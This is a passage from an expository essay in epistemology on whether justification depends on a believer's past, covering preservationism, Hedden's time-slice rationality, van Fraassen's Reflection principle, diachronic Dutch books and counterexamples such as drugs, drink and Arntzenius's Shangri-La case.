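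The diner's later reasoning wouldn't have justified her at the start even if the dinner had taken place last year and the whole evening were now equally settled. So the fact that the future hasn't happened yet doesn't explain the difference between past and future reasoning. A better explanation is that only past reasoning can cause a present belief. Frise replies that nobody has explained why justification should run only in the direction of causation, and thinks that causation matters to a different question.

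This reply depends on a distinction between having justification for a belief (propositional justification) and holding the belief because of that justification (doxastic justification). A juror who has seen conclusive evidence of guilt has justification for believing the defendant guilty, but if she believes it only because she dislikes his haircut, her belief is not justified. Frise accepts that causes, and so perhaps the past, may affect whether someone believes for good reasons, but the time-slice view Frise defends is about whether the person has justification at all.

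Frise imagines a diner who reasons correctly to $3.10 but never forms the belief. She seems to have justification for believing it just after she finishes. If that justification depends only on the past, she will still have it in five years, because the past will not have changed, which is absurd. If it lasts for a fixed time, any choice of time looks arbitrary. If it lasts for as long as she can recall her result, it depends at least partly on the present, and a time-slice theorist can claim that this present ability alone explains her justification.

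The argument is ingenious but proves less than Frise thinks. Many things have a status that depends on the past but not the future. A banknote is genuine because the central bank printed it, and a blank sheet that the bank will print tomorrow is not money today. This is not arbitrary, because printing turns the paper into money. A historical theorist can similarly say that a justified belief is a good response to evidence, and that nobody can respond to evidence before it arrives. Frise would object that this explains only what it is to believe for good reasons. But Goldman's cases are about beliefs that Sally actually holds, so Goldman could accept Frise's view about having justification and still maintain that a belief she got from the tabloid is badly founded.

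The banknote comparison also helps with the diner who never forms a belief. A usable note must be in one piece now and must have come from the bank. The second requirement is still needed because a perfect forgery is in one piece too. In the same way, a historical theorist can require both good reasoning in the past and the ability to recall its result now. Frise thinks the ability would be enough without the reasoning, but the careless diner also has the ability, and whether she is justified is what is in dispute. The comparison shows that treating the past and the future differently need not be arbitrary. It doesn't show that justification works like the value of a banknote, since justification might be more like temperature, which depends only on how a thing is now.

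Frise also claims that Goldman's account makes having justification depend on the future. On that account, a person has justification for a belief if she could apply a reliable way of thinking to her present state of mind and would shortly arrive at a justified belief. Frise imagines two men who are exactly alike up to now and who search their memories in the same way. One will find the answer and the other won't, so Goldman's account seems to give them different justification now. A defender of Goldman could avoid this result by appealing to how likely the method is to succeed, which is the same for both men now, whatever happens later.

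### Forgotten sources that turn out to be bad

In an earlier paper, Frise makes a stronger case against preservationism, using an example in which someone learns that a source she has forgotten was unreliable. Years ago, a woman called Brown read a textbook, *United States History*, and formed a belief based on it. She still holds the belief but has forgotten where it came from. Today she learns that the book is mostly false. A second woman, as similar to Brown as possible, got the same belief from a different book and also learns that *United States History* is mostly false.

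Frise argues that preservationists have no good account of this. If the discovery removes Brown's justification, she has no sign of the loss, and the other woman keeps hers despite learning exactly the same thing. Since people remember few of their sources, they would constantly lose justification without noticing. If the discovery does not affect Brown's justification, then forgetting has protected her belief from a defeater. That is uncomfortable for preservationists, because part of their view's appeal was that it did not reward forgetting. Brown could also justifiably keep her old belief, even though someone who knew the book was unreliable could not justifiably form the same belief from it today.

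A calculation with credences gives a more sensible answer than either of these. Suppose Brown's credence in the claim was 0.90. She thinks there is a 2% chance that she got it from *United States History*, and that claims of this kind in the book are true only 30% of the time. Her new credence should be

0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.30 ≈ 0.89

The other woman should make the same small adjustment if she also can't tell where her belief came from. If Brown then finds her old copy with the passage underlined, and has no other support for the claim, her credence should fall to about 0.30. On this approach, a source affects what each woman should believe only to the extent that she has evidence she used it, which fits the time-slice view better than preservationism.

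Frise's other two objections are weaker. One concerns Smith, who has forgotten the good evidence for one of his beliefs, and a duplicate of Smith who has just come into existence with the same apparent memories, which in his case are all misleading. If the duplicate's belief is unjustified, then two people with identical minds differ in justification although neither has done anything wrong. If it is justified, something other than preservation must justify it, and the same thing could presumably justify Smith's. Preservationists could accept this and say that Smith's belief has two kinds of support, but then they would no longer need preservation to explain why he is justified.

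The remaining objection concerns failed recall. Suppose three men have kept the same justified belief, and someone asks them about it. The first recalls the answer vividly, the second recalls it dimly, and the third cannot recall it. If this failure doesn't reduce the third man's justification, he is as justified as the first and so more justified than the second. If it does, Frise thinks the best explanation is that the failure suggests he is no longer disposed to recall the answer. This would make the disposition essential, as on Conee and Feldman's simpler theory.

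Preservationists could reply that vivid recall adds justification to what memory has preserved. Frise doubts this, because a belief that was just short of knowledge could then become knowledge merely by coming to mind. But Frise also cites psychological research finding that ease of recall is generally a reliable guide to how confident to be. If so, it would not be strange for an easily recalled answer to gain a little support.

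### Whether memory is like a diary

The credence calculation treats Brown's belief like a report from somebody whose sources she doesn't know. Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, argues that memory does not usually work like this. A detective examines some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later he tells the chief of police that it was Plum, without thinking about the clues. In Barnett's view, the detective's justification still depends on whether the clues support his conclusion, while the chief's justification depends on the chief's reasons for trusting the detective. The detective is in the chief's position only years later, when he has forgotten the whole case and finds his conclusion in an old diary, as in Foley's diary problem.

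Barnett rejects the "diary model", according to which people are always in that position towards their own memories. On this model, the detective's evidence when he speaks to the chief is that he seems to remember that it was Plum. Barnett compares three situations to show what is wrong with the model.

Suppose two strangers, Sherlock and Clouseau, each tell you something. Sherlock has good reasons for his claim and Clouseau doesn't, but you have no evidence about which of them is more reliable. It would be irrational to believe one and not the other, and Barnett concludes that you are equally justified in believing each claim. The same applies to two entries in a forgotten diary, one you originally believed for good reasons and one for bad reasons.

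Now suppose you formed one belief for good reasons on Monday and another for bad reasons on Tuesday. On Wednesday you recall both conclusions without thinking about the reasons, though you have not forgotten them. This time it could be reasonable to keep Monday's belief and drop Tuesday's, because the bad reasons for Tuesday's belief are still in your memory. Barnett concludes that one belief can be justified while the other is not, because each is still based on its original reasons, whether or not you are thinking about them. If the diary model were right, the detective's reasons for suspecting Plum would change from the clues to his apparent memory whenever his attention wandered, which Barnett finds implausible.

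This is a good argument against the diary model, but it covers only reasons a person still has stored somewhere. Barnett leaves forgotten evidence as a hard case. The comparison with two diary entries may even support the time-slice view. Suppose Sally has two beliefs about vegetables, one from the *Times* and one from the *Enquirer*, and has forgotten both sources. She could not reasonably keep one and drop the other, any more than she could pick between two unexplained entries in her diary.

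In *Internalism, Stored Beliefs, and Forgotten Evidence*, Barnett resists using this kind of argument to rule out a role for the past. Barnett agrees that justification depends on a person's own perspective, but treats whether that perspective includes earlier states of mind as a separate question. Someone could therefore claim that Sally's perspective still includes having read the *Times*. But it is hard to see how this would help her, since she cannot use it to choose between her two beliefs.

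### Hedden's time-slice rationality

Conditionalization connects a person's credences at different times, so it belongs on the historical side of the dispute. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues for giving it up. He holds that what someone ought to think at a time never depends directly on what she thinks at other times, and that her beliefs about her own past or future opinions should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's opinions. Christensen's principle of impartiality is similar to the second claim.

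One of Hedden's arguments is that conditionalization does not allow for forgetting. Someone eating cereal is certain of what she is having for breakfast. In ten years she will not remember it, and it would be absurd for her to stay certain. A related case about travellers to Shangri-La involves memories that might be fake.

Hedden also uses a puzzle about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and creates an exact copy in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is either of these people. Conditionalization would require the copy in Los Angeles to build on the woman's earlier credences only if they are the same person. Hedden thinks we need to know only the copy's current evidence to know what she should believe.

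Hedden's replacement uses a single starting set of probabilities, P, that captures how plausible every claim is before any evidence comes in. At each moment, a person's credence in a claim H should be

Cr(H) = P(H | all the evidence she has at that moment)

As long as a person only gains evidence, Hedden's rule gives the same results as conditionalization. The doctor with a credence of 0.30 that her patient is sick would still move to about 0.66 after a positive test. If she later forgets the test altogether, she should stay at 0.66 under conditionalization, since she has learned nothing new, but go back to 0.30 under Hedden's rule.

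### Changing one's mind for no reason

One worry is that if people's earlier opinions have no authority over them, they could believe something different every hour. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at every meal without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a conference of physicists who hold the same range of views does not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists have different evidence, while Frank's stays the same all day. Hedden also accepts Uniqueness, the thesis that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. If this is true, Frank must be wrong for most of the day, and we can criticize him without a rule about consistency over time.

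In *Don't Stop Believing* (2015), the philosopher Jennifer Carr replies that the time-slice approach permits people to discard evidence and to change their minds for no reason. The seriousness of the second charge depends on whether Uniqueness is true. Many philosophers reject Uniqueness and think that two jurors can hear the same evidence and reasonably end up with different credences, such as 0.6 and 0.7. If so, one juror could switch between 0.6 and 0.7 every hour and be reasonable at every moment, though something has clearly gone wrong. Hedden answers that jurors usually have different background knowledge, and that a juror can fall short of perfect rationality without being foolish. He also offers people who reject Uniqueness a fallback principle, that it is irrational at any given time to be disposed to abandon one's credences for no reason. Hedden admits that this would not rule out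 every such change, because people don't always act on their dispositions.

The charge about discarding evidence is harder to answer. Suppose that, without realizing it, the doctor tends to forget negative test results, along with having ordered the test, but always remembers positive ones. She has a 41% chance of ending up with a credence of 0.66 that the patient is sick, and a 59% chance of going back to 0.30. Her average credence after testing will be about 0.45, although she started at 0.30 and the test is fair. At every moment her credence fits the evidence she has, so it satisfies Hedden's rule.

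If she knew about her habit and knew that she always orders the test, the problem would disappear. She could take not remembering a result as a sign that it was negative, and lower her credence to about 0.05. When she doesn't know, a time-slice theorist can still criticize how she keeps records and say that throwing away evidence on purpose is a bad decision. This seems right, but it faults only how she gathers and stores information, and many people will think that something is also wrong with the resulting credence.

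Critics of Hedden can also appeal to a set of bets. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in E, and a credence of 0.75 in H on the supposition that E is true. But if she learns E, her credence in H will be only 0.65, contrary to conditionalization. A bookmaker offers her two bets now and a third later if E is true. Each bet is fair by her credences when it is offered.

| | E and H | E and not-H | Not-E |
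|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on H, cancelled if E is false | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet on E | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Later bet against H | −$35 | +$65 | Not offered |
| Net result | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

She loses $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares her earlier and later selves to the two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what they judge best and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Nobody concludes that either suspect is irrational, and Hedden thinks the same goes for the two selves. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks a person is responsible for her own plans in a way that two strangers are not responsible for each other's.

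### What to do with a bare conclusion

The engineer's memory of having made calculations is evidence she has now, so even a strict time-slice theorist can let her rely on it. The views differ in practice when she has lost that memory too. Suppose a colleague asks about the bridge design, and all she has is a firm conviction that it is unsafe.

Preservationists would tell someone who has forgotten her reasons for a belief that it is still justified if it was justified originally and nothing has defeated it. She can look for defeaters, but she has no way to check whether the belief was justified originally, so she can't tell whether the rule applies to her. Preservationists also disagree about how confident she may be. As Frise notes, David Owens thinks such a belief keeps at least its original degree of justification, while Michael Huemer thinks the justification eventually weakens. An epistemic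 conservative would give her the simpler advice to keep believing it until she finds a reason to doubt it.

Barnett's account gives her a reason to try to remember before she answers. If the calculations are still somewhere in her memory, whether her belief is justified depends on them, and she may be able to recall and check them. If they are gone, Hedden would have her ask how strong her conviction is as evidence, given everything else she knows. If she has checked similar convictions about steel bridges before and 85% of them were right, then without more specific evidence, her credence that the design is unsafe should be about 0.85. If she felt just as sure about the health benefits of broccoli but had no record of how often such convictions were right, she should probably be less confident.

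## The Reflection principle and the arguments for it

Someone who has kept only a bare conclusion from the past can at least ask how often such conclusions have turned out to be right. For opinions a person has not formed yet, van Fraassen's Reflection principle of 1984 sets a much stricter rule:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

Cr0 stands for a person's credences now, Cr1 for her credences at some later time, and r for a particular number. On the supposition that her later credence in A will be 0.8, her credence in A now should also be 0.8. She should therefore treat her later self as an expert on every subject. The statistician Michael Goldstein published essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle a year before van Fraassen did, as van Fraassen acknowledged in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995).

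The formula concerns only her current credences. "My credence will be 0.8" is a claim about the future, like "it will rain on Tuesday", and she can suppose it is true without yet having that credence. So whether she satisfies Reflection today does not depend on what her credences turn out to be tomorrow.

Suppose a football fan has a credence of 0.5 that her team will win promotion this season. She expects her credence to be either 0.8 or 0.2 in a month, and considers the two equally likely. If she expects match results to change her credence, she will probably agree that, supposing she reaches 0.8, the team's chances are 80%. But if she thinks only her mood will change it, then supposing that she will reach 0.8 gives her no evidence about the team. Her credence in promotion on that supposition is still 0.5, so she violates Reflection.

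### Expected future credence

Reflection implies that a person's present credence should equal her expected future credence. By the laws of probability, her credence in A is a weighted average of her credences in A on each of a complete list of exclusive suppositions. If the suppositions are the different values her later credence might have, then

Cr0(A) = the sum, over every r, of Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) × Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r)

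Under Reflection, the last factor is simply r, so

Cr0(A) = the sum, over every r, of Cr0(Cr1(A) = r) × r

So if the man who worries about infections has an expected future credence above his present one, he violates Reflection.

For a single claim, a person's current credence can equal her expected future credence even if she violates Reflection. The moody fan's expected future credence in promotion is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is also her current credence. She violates Reflection because she does not trust whichever opinion she ends up with, even though she expects her future errors to cancel out on average.

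### Why an ideal reasoner satisfies Reflection

Briggs proves that the fan who expects to learn from match results can be sure of satisfying Reflection if she meets a few conditions. She must have a list of the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true. She must be certain that she will learn the true one and nothing more, and that she will conditionalize on it. She must also know her present conditional credences.

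Suppose she might learn one of three things about next weekend: her team wins (credence 0.3), it draws while its closest rival loses (0.2), or something else happens (0.5). Her credence in promotion is 0.8 given either of the first two and 0.2 given the third. Because she is certain that she will conditionalize, she knows that her credence in promotion will become 0.8 if and only if one of the first two happens. Her credence that one of them will happen is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Her credence that one of them will happen and the team will win promotion is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Her credence in promotion, given that her future credence in it will be 0.8, is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, as Reflection requires.

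The general proof takes the same steps. Let E1, E2 and so on be all the pieces of evidence that would bring her credence in A to r. Then

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = [r × Cr0(E1) + r × Cr0(E2) + …] / [Cr0(E1) + Cr0(E2) + …] = r

If she might read a false report of the match, or overreact to a true one, reaching 0.8 would no longer guarantee that one of the first two results had occurred, and the terms would not cancel. Most counterexamples to Reflection depend on such a possibility.

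For someone who meets all the conditions, Reflection is a theorem and needs no further defence. Van Fraassen meant it to apply much more widely. He doesn't think rational people have to change their opinions only by conditionalizing, and he wanted a rule that would still constrain them when they change their opinions in other ways.

### A Dutch book across time

Van Fraassen originally argued for the wider claim with a Dutch book across time, like the one against people who violate conditionalization. Suppose a bookmaker knows the moody fan's credences. The fan thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her credence in promotion will reach 0.8, and her current credence in promotion, conditional on its doing so, is 0.5.

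Today the bookmaker buys a ticket from her for 50 cents. The ticket pays $1 if the team wins promotion, and they will cancel the sale if her credence in promotion does not reach 0.8 next month. He also bets her 15 cents, at even odds, that her credence will not reach 0.8. If it does, he sells her an identical ticket for 80 cents. Each bet is fair by her credences when he offers it. The table shows the bookmaker's gains, which are her losses.

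| | Reaches 0.8, promotion | Reaches 0.8, no promotion | Does not reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: buys ticket for $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |
| Bet 2: bets against her reaching 0.8 | −$0.15 | −$0.15 | +$0.15 |
| Bet 3: sells ticket for $0.80 | −$0.20 | +$0.80 | Not offered |
| Net result | +$0.15 | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |

If her credence reaches 0.8, the bookmaker has bought a ticket for 50 cents and sold one for 80, so he makes 30 cents whether or not the team wins promotion. If her credence doesn't reach 0.8, the tickets earn him nothing. He loses 15 cents on the even bet in the first case and wins 15 cents on it in the second, so he makes 15 cents overall either way.

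In general, his gain is d × (r − n), where r is her later credence in the claim, n is her present credence in it supposing she will reach r, and d is her present credence that she will reach r. If n is higher than r, he takes the other side of every bet. He can therefore profit from any gap between n and r, as long as d is above 0 and below 1.

Van Fraassen also describes a version without betting. A boy considers one block worth three marbles, and knows that in a year he will consider one marble worth three blocks. He will trade three marbles for one block today, and next year he will trade nine blocks to get the marbles back. He ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks, a loss he could have foreseen.

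### Whether the fan would take the bets

David Christensen objected in 1991 that opinions held at different times don't have to fit together. A Dutch book made on a single day shows that opinions someone holds at the same time conflict, but a book made across time shows only that she disagrees with her later self, which is no worse than two people disagreeing. Briggs replies that people could not draw inferences or make plans unless their earlier and later opinions fitted together better than those of two strangers. People must be free to change their minds, but they should not adopt policies that would lead to changes they now consider senseless.

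This is a better defence of conditionalization than of Reflection. Conditionalization is a policy that the fan can adopt today, and she has reason to fault herself if she adopts a worse one. But she only predicts that she will follow her moods and has not adopted a policy of doing so.

Another objection is that the fan would see the loss coming. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that someone who violates Reflection and can foresee the last bet will refuse the first. Isaac Levi had argued the same in 1987. The fan knows that if her mood lifts, she will be glad to pay 80 cents for a ticket, so she can see that agreeing to the first two bets would cost her 15 cents whatever happened, and she turns them down. Maher compares the later bet to a tax. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely would refuse an even bet on rain if she had to pay tax on her winnings and couldn't deduct her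 losses, but her refusal wouldn't show that she had some other credence in rain.

The bookmaker might try to keep his last offer a surprise. Suppose the fan thinks that, if she reaches 0.8, there is only a 10% chance that he will come back with the third bet. Agreeing to the first two bets then has an expected cost of only 1.5 cents, so he could persuade her by paying her 2 cents. If he does come back, she will end up 13 cents worse off. But she was not certain to lose when she agreed, and Maher points out that it isn't irrational to risk a loss for a reward. Maher also thinks the argument would be circular if it assumed that rational people never expect to make choices they now disapprove of, because that simply restates Reflection.

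Brian Skyrms replied to Levi and Maher in 1993, and Briggs finds the reply compelling. The bookmaker can restore the book by announcing that he will make the third offer whether or not she accepts the first two. If she refuses them, she has a 50% chance of later paying 80 cents for a ticket she now values at 50, an expected loss of 15 cents. If she accepts them, she will lose 15 cents for certain. The two options are equally good by her present credences. If the bookmaker adds one cent, she should accept, knowingly taking a certain loss of 14 cents.

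So foresight does not always protect her, but this version of the story also makes her look less foolish. She accepts a sure loss as insurance against what she expects to do next month, much as someone who overspends might pay a bank to lock up her savings. Her loss comes from her moodiness, and her present credences seem to be a sensible response to it.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs turns this thought into a general distinction between incoherence and self-doubt. A woman who believes both that the team will win promotion and that it won't is incoherent, because her beliefs cannot both be true. A woman who believes that she has these two beliefs is only doubting herself. She must be wrong about something, either about what she believes or about whether the team will win promotion. But her belief about herself could well be true, and she might have good evidence for it.

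Briggs proposes a test for whether a Dutch book reveals incoherence or self-doubt. We keep the person's actual bets fixed and ask how they would turn out in every possible situation, including those in which her credences are different. The Dutch book reveals incoherence if she loses in all of them, and self-doubt if she loses only in situations where her credences would lead her to make those bets.

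Suppose the fan's credence falls to 0.2, so the bookmaker never offers the third bet and she loses 15 cents. If her credence had instead risen to 0.8 and the team had missed promotion, the two bets she made would have brought her 65 cents, with 50 from the ticket and 15 from the side bet. She would also have made the third bet in that situation and lost her gain, but the test counts only the bets she actually made. On Briggs's account, then, the book reveals her suspicion that she will fail to conditionalize, which may be entirely reasonable.

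The Dutch book against someone who violates conditionalization is different because the last bet depends on what she has learned, such as the result of a match, not on her later credence. If she can't be mistaken about what she has learned, she loses in every situation the test considers. Briggs can therefore accept the Dutch book argument for conditionalization and reject the one for Reflection.

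The philosopher Anna Mahtani has found a problem with this test, and Rescorla considers the problem decisive in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. Suppose we restrict Reflection to people who will know for certain whether their later credence is r. The restricted rule is no more plausible than the original, because the fan could know exactly how confident she was even if a good mood had caused her confidence. But people who violate the restricted rule count as incoherent under Briggs's test.

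Rescorla's own explanation is that the bookmaker has to know the fan's later credence infallibly. If it reaches 0.8 and he mistakenly thinks it hasn't, he won't make the third offer. If the team then misses promotion, she keeps her 65 cents. He could ask her, but people make mistakes about their own credences too. Rescorla considers situations in which a person becomes certain of one claim, possibly false, from a known list. In these situations, no set of bets guarantees a loss to someone who conditionalizes and obeys the laws of probability, even if she violates Reflection. Someone who follows any other rule for updating is still open to a guaranteed loss.

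Rescorla's result separates the two principles without relying on Briggs's test, but it doesn't seem to fully explain what is wrong with the Dutch book against Reflection. If the bookmaker could read the fan's mind perfectly, he could guarantee her a loss, but she would have no more reason than before to trust a credence that came from her mood. Briggs's idea that the loss reflects an expected failure of reasoning explains this better, even if the test needs revising.

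### Credences as commitments

Van Fraassen also defended Reflection without relying on the bets. He thinks that when someone says how likely a thing seems to her, she is making a commitment, much like a promise, as well as describing her own mind. If a man says that he might not marry you even if he promised to, he undermines his own promises in advance. Van Fraassen thinks that the fan similarly undermines her own opinions when she says that promotion would be only 50% likely even if she became 80% confident of it.

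In the 1995 paper, van Fraassen imagines proposing to a woman who replies that she fully intends to marry him, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage when nothing outside the person's control gets in the way. He might believe both statements and still feel that something had gone wrong. She is treating her intention as a symptom from which to predict her behaviour, when the decision is hers to make.

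Van Fraassen applies the same idea to belief. In his example, a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, the philosophical view that everything is physical. She is not a materialist, but she learns that her diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should say that, now that she has been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict her conversion. She may come to feel more sympathy for materialism, but she can allow for that when she forms her considered opinion. If the deficiency would leave her unable to do this, van Fraassen would not count what she says under its influence as a genuine opinion, so Reflection would not apply to it.

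Maher agrees that a credence is a kind of commitment but thinks the comparison with promises fails. Someone who says she might break a promise is saying she might act against a commitment she will have at the time. The fan, by contrast, expects to bet next month in line with whatever credence she then has. She only declines to endorse that credence now. Maher thinks a better comparison is with someone who says, "If I ever decided to marry you, I would be making a foolish choice." Saying this does not show a lack of integrity.

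Maher seems right about this. Van Fraassen's defence works best when the change is under the person's control. If the fan can notice her moods and correct for them, she should plan to do so, and then she has no reason to expect a good mood to move her credence to 0.8. If she can't correct for them, van Fraassen can still save the principle by denying that the later credence is really hers. But this excludes the disputed cases from the principle without showing that people should defer to their later credences in those cases.

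### The general principle of 1995

By 1995, van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on Dutch books, because they tie questions about opinion to a decision theory that may be too simple. He proposed a more general principle, that a person's current opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may have at a later time.

His main example is a weather forecaster who gives a forecast at 6 p.m. and updates it at 8 a.m. with overnight data. One evening the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain, but someone who studies his procedures manual finds that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data come in. This is a defect even if nobody bets against him, because people who must decide in the evening whether to take an umbrella the next day rely on his forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, and by his own procedures it is too high. The principle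 also covers people without exact credences, such as someone who thinks only that rain is between two and three times as likely as not.

This requirement implies the original principle for anyone who has exact credences and will know what they are, because van Fraassen also counts as an opinion a person's expected value for any uncertain quantity, including the payoff of a bet. It seems to demand much less when applied only to the moody fan's credence of 0.5, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

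To see how, consider the third bet from the fan's side. If her credence reaches 0.8, she gains 20 cents if the team wins promotion and loses 80 cents if it doesn't. If her credence does not reach 0.8, there is no bet. Next month she will value this arrangement at zero in either case, because the bet will be either fair or cancelled. The range of her possible later valuations therefore contains only zero, so she must value it at zero today. This requires that

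0.20 × Cr0(A and Cr1(A) = 0.8) = 0.80 × Cr0(not-A and Cr1(A) = 0.8)

Supposing that she will reach 0.8, she must consider promotion four times as likely as not, so her credence on that supposition must be 0.8. The moody fan values the arrangement today at minus 15 cents, so she violates the general principle too.

The forecaster is a persuasive example because he wrote the manual and can rewrite it. He has no excuse for publishing a figure when he knows which way his own procedures are bound to move it. The fan hasn't endorsed her moods as a procedure, and it is less clear that she should change her present credences to fit them. Van Fraassen describes a violation as a symptom that a person can't regard herself as following a rational policy for changing her opinions. The fan might accept this description and reply that she is right not to regard changes caused by her moods as following such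 a policy.

### Staying close to one's later credences

The philosopher Robbie Williams argues for Reflection using distances between credences instead of bets. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization*, a 2013 blog post, illustrates the argument with someone about to do an experiment. Her credence in some claim is now 0.5, and her updating rule will change it to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the result. Moving to 0.3 now would bring her closer to all three of those credences, reducing the distances from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.1 and zero. Williams thinks it is irrational to be further than necessary from every credence one's own rule might recommend.

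Applied to all her credences at once, the argument leads to a form of Reflection. If her present credences aren't a weighted average of the sets of credences she might have later, she can move closer to all of those sets at once. This holds for a wide family of distance measures, including squared distance. The weights must be her present credences in the three results. For example, her later credence in the first result will be 1 if that result occurs and 0 otherwise, so the average is simply the weight on that result, and it has to match her present credence in it. Her present credence in any claim must therefore equal her expected future credence in it.

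Another question in the post is why anyone should want to be close to her later credences. Presumably she wants to be close to the truth and thinks her later credences will be closer to it than her present ones. But even if they were certain to be closer, getting closer to them would not always bring her closer to the truth. A hiker can get closer to a friend who is nearer the hut than she is and still end up further from the hut. If the person merely expects her later credences to be more accurate, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace have already given a simpler argument that conditionalizing is the plan she should expect to give the most accurate results.

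The post therefore suggests a different version, on which her present credences are irrational if all her possible later selves would expect some other set of credences to be more accurate. In the example, whichever of the three credences she ends up with, she will judge that 0.3 was a better starting point than 0.5.

This version gives a better reason to care about her later credences, but both versions assume that she endorses the rule that will produce them. If her credence will be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 only because someone is going to hypnotize her, it isn't a mistake for her current credence to be far from all three.

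### Reflection and conditionalization

Given such a rule, the post proves that the form of Reflection that equates present credence with expected future credence holds exactly when the rule is conditionalization. Van Fraassen also thought that conditionalization implies Reflection, so that anyone who rejects Reflection must also reject conditionalization. He found it remarkable that philosophers who had accepted conditionalization for years complained only when he proposed Reflection.

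Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither conditionalization nor Reflection entails the other. According to Briggs, Weisberg found that van Fraassen had confused the opinions a person might actually reach with those she thinks she might reach. Two more fans show the difference. The first will in fact conditionalize perfectly on every match result but wrongly suspects that her moods will influence her, so she obeys conditionalization and violates Reflection. The second is certain today that she will conditionalize, and so satisfies Reflection today, but she violates conditionalization next month when she gets carried away after a lucky win.

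The blog post's proof is consistent with this, because it only compares a person's credences with a rule she endorses, whether or not she will follow the rule or expects to. Weisberg accepts that the two principles can be connected but thinks the connections depend on poor assumptions about how well people know their own minds. For example, the proof for the ideal fan required her to know her own conditional credences exactly. Otherwise she could not tell which results would bring her credence to 0.8.

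A looser connection holds even for people who don't update on definite pieces of evidence. *Superconditioning* (2024) shows that a change in someone's credences can be represented as conditionalization if and only if a general form of Reflection links her earlier credences to her possible later ones. For example, a scout who watches a player for an hour might become more confident in him without being able to say what she learned. If her credences satisfy this form of Reflection, we can still treat the change as a response to evidence.

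Maher makes the related suggestion that regarding a possible change in your credences as learning is the same thing as satisfying Reflection with respect to it. Suppose you know that a skilled magician can make a coin land however he likes, and that he will tell you truthfully how it is going to land if you ask. You expect to become certain of the outcome by asking him, and you already trust the certainty you will have. Now suppose instead that he has no idea how the coin will land but is so persuasive that you will believe whatever he says. You will become just as certain, but you don't think you will have learned anything. On Maher's view, the moody fan can violate Reflection without making a mistake, because she doesn't expect her moods to teach her anything about football.

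## When not to defer to one's later opinion

People may expect a later credence to come from learning, a mood or both, and they need to know how far to trust it in each case. Briggs collects six kinds of counterexample to Reflection, roughly following the classification in Bovens's *P and I will believe that not-p* (1995). The cases go wrong in different ways, and Briggs thinks that one kind, properly understood, isn't a counterexample.

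### Drugs and drink

Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a man is certain that he will take it tonight. Under Reflection, he should already be 99% confident that he can fly, because he will be that confident later. But he knows that the drug has no effect on anyone's ability to fly.

Maher gives the example of a woman who is sure that she can't drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that after ten drinks she would think she could. If she knows she will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires her to be certain now that she will be able to drive safely afterwards. Someone might force the drinks on her, so it doesn't help to reply that a rational person would drink less. One could also reply that the drunk woman would be a different person, so her opinion wouldn't be the sober woman's future opinion.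 Maher finds this reply desperate, because nobody really believes that ten drinks would end their existence.

Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw a period when his mind would not work properly. Van Fraassen would not count what people say in such a state as their genuine opinion. Maher asks what would follow if you accepted Reflection even for drugs. Suppose a bookmaker will pay you $1 if you call a coin toss correctly and take $2 if you get it wrong. If your credence in heads is 0.5, the bet has an expected loss of 50 cents, so you decline it. You can also take a free and harmless drug that will make you certain of one outcome, though you don't know which. Under Reflection, you would trust that future certainty and expect to win $1 by taking the drug and betting, so taking it would be rational. But your call would be no better than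 a random one, and you would still lose 50 cents on average.

You should sometimes defer to your later opinion even when a drug causes it. Maher adds a genie to the example who makes the coin land whichever way the drug has led you to believe it will. You should then trust your later certainty, because it will match how the coin lands.

### Forgetting dinner and travelling to Shangri-La

In William Talbott's example, a woman is eating spaghetti for dinner. She knows that she will eventually forget this and remember only that she has spaghetti about 10% of the time. Her credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.10, but it would be absurd for her to lower it to 0.10 while the plate is in front of her. The later credence will be sensible given how little she will know about the dinner by then, but she knows more tonight.

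Frank Arntzenius's example is stranger, because the traveller forgets nothing. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether she goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, so she takes the mountain path. When she arrives, her memories of the mountains will be genuine, but she will realize that she would have the same memories if she had come by sea. Her credence that she came by the mountains will therefore fall to 0.5. Reflection implies that it should already be 0.5 while she is looking at the mountains.

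Briggs thinks this case has the same structure as the dinner case. In both, the person will stop relying on something she now knows. Van Fraassen's comparison with Ulysses fits neither case well, since neither woman will be drugged or irrational.

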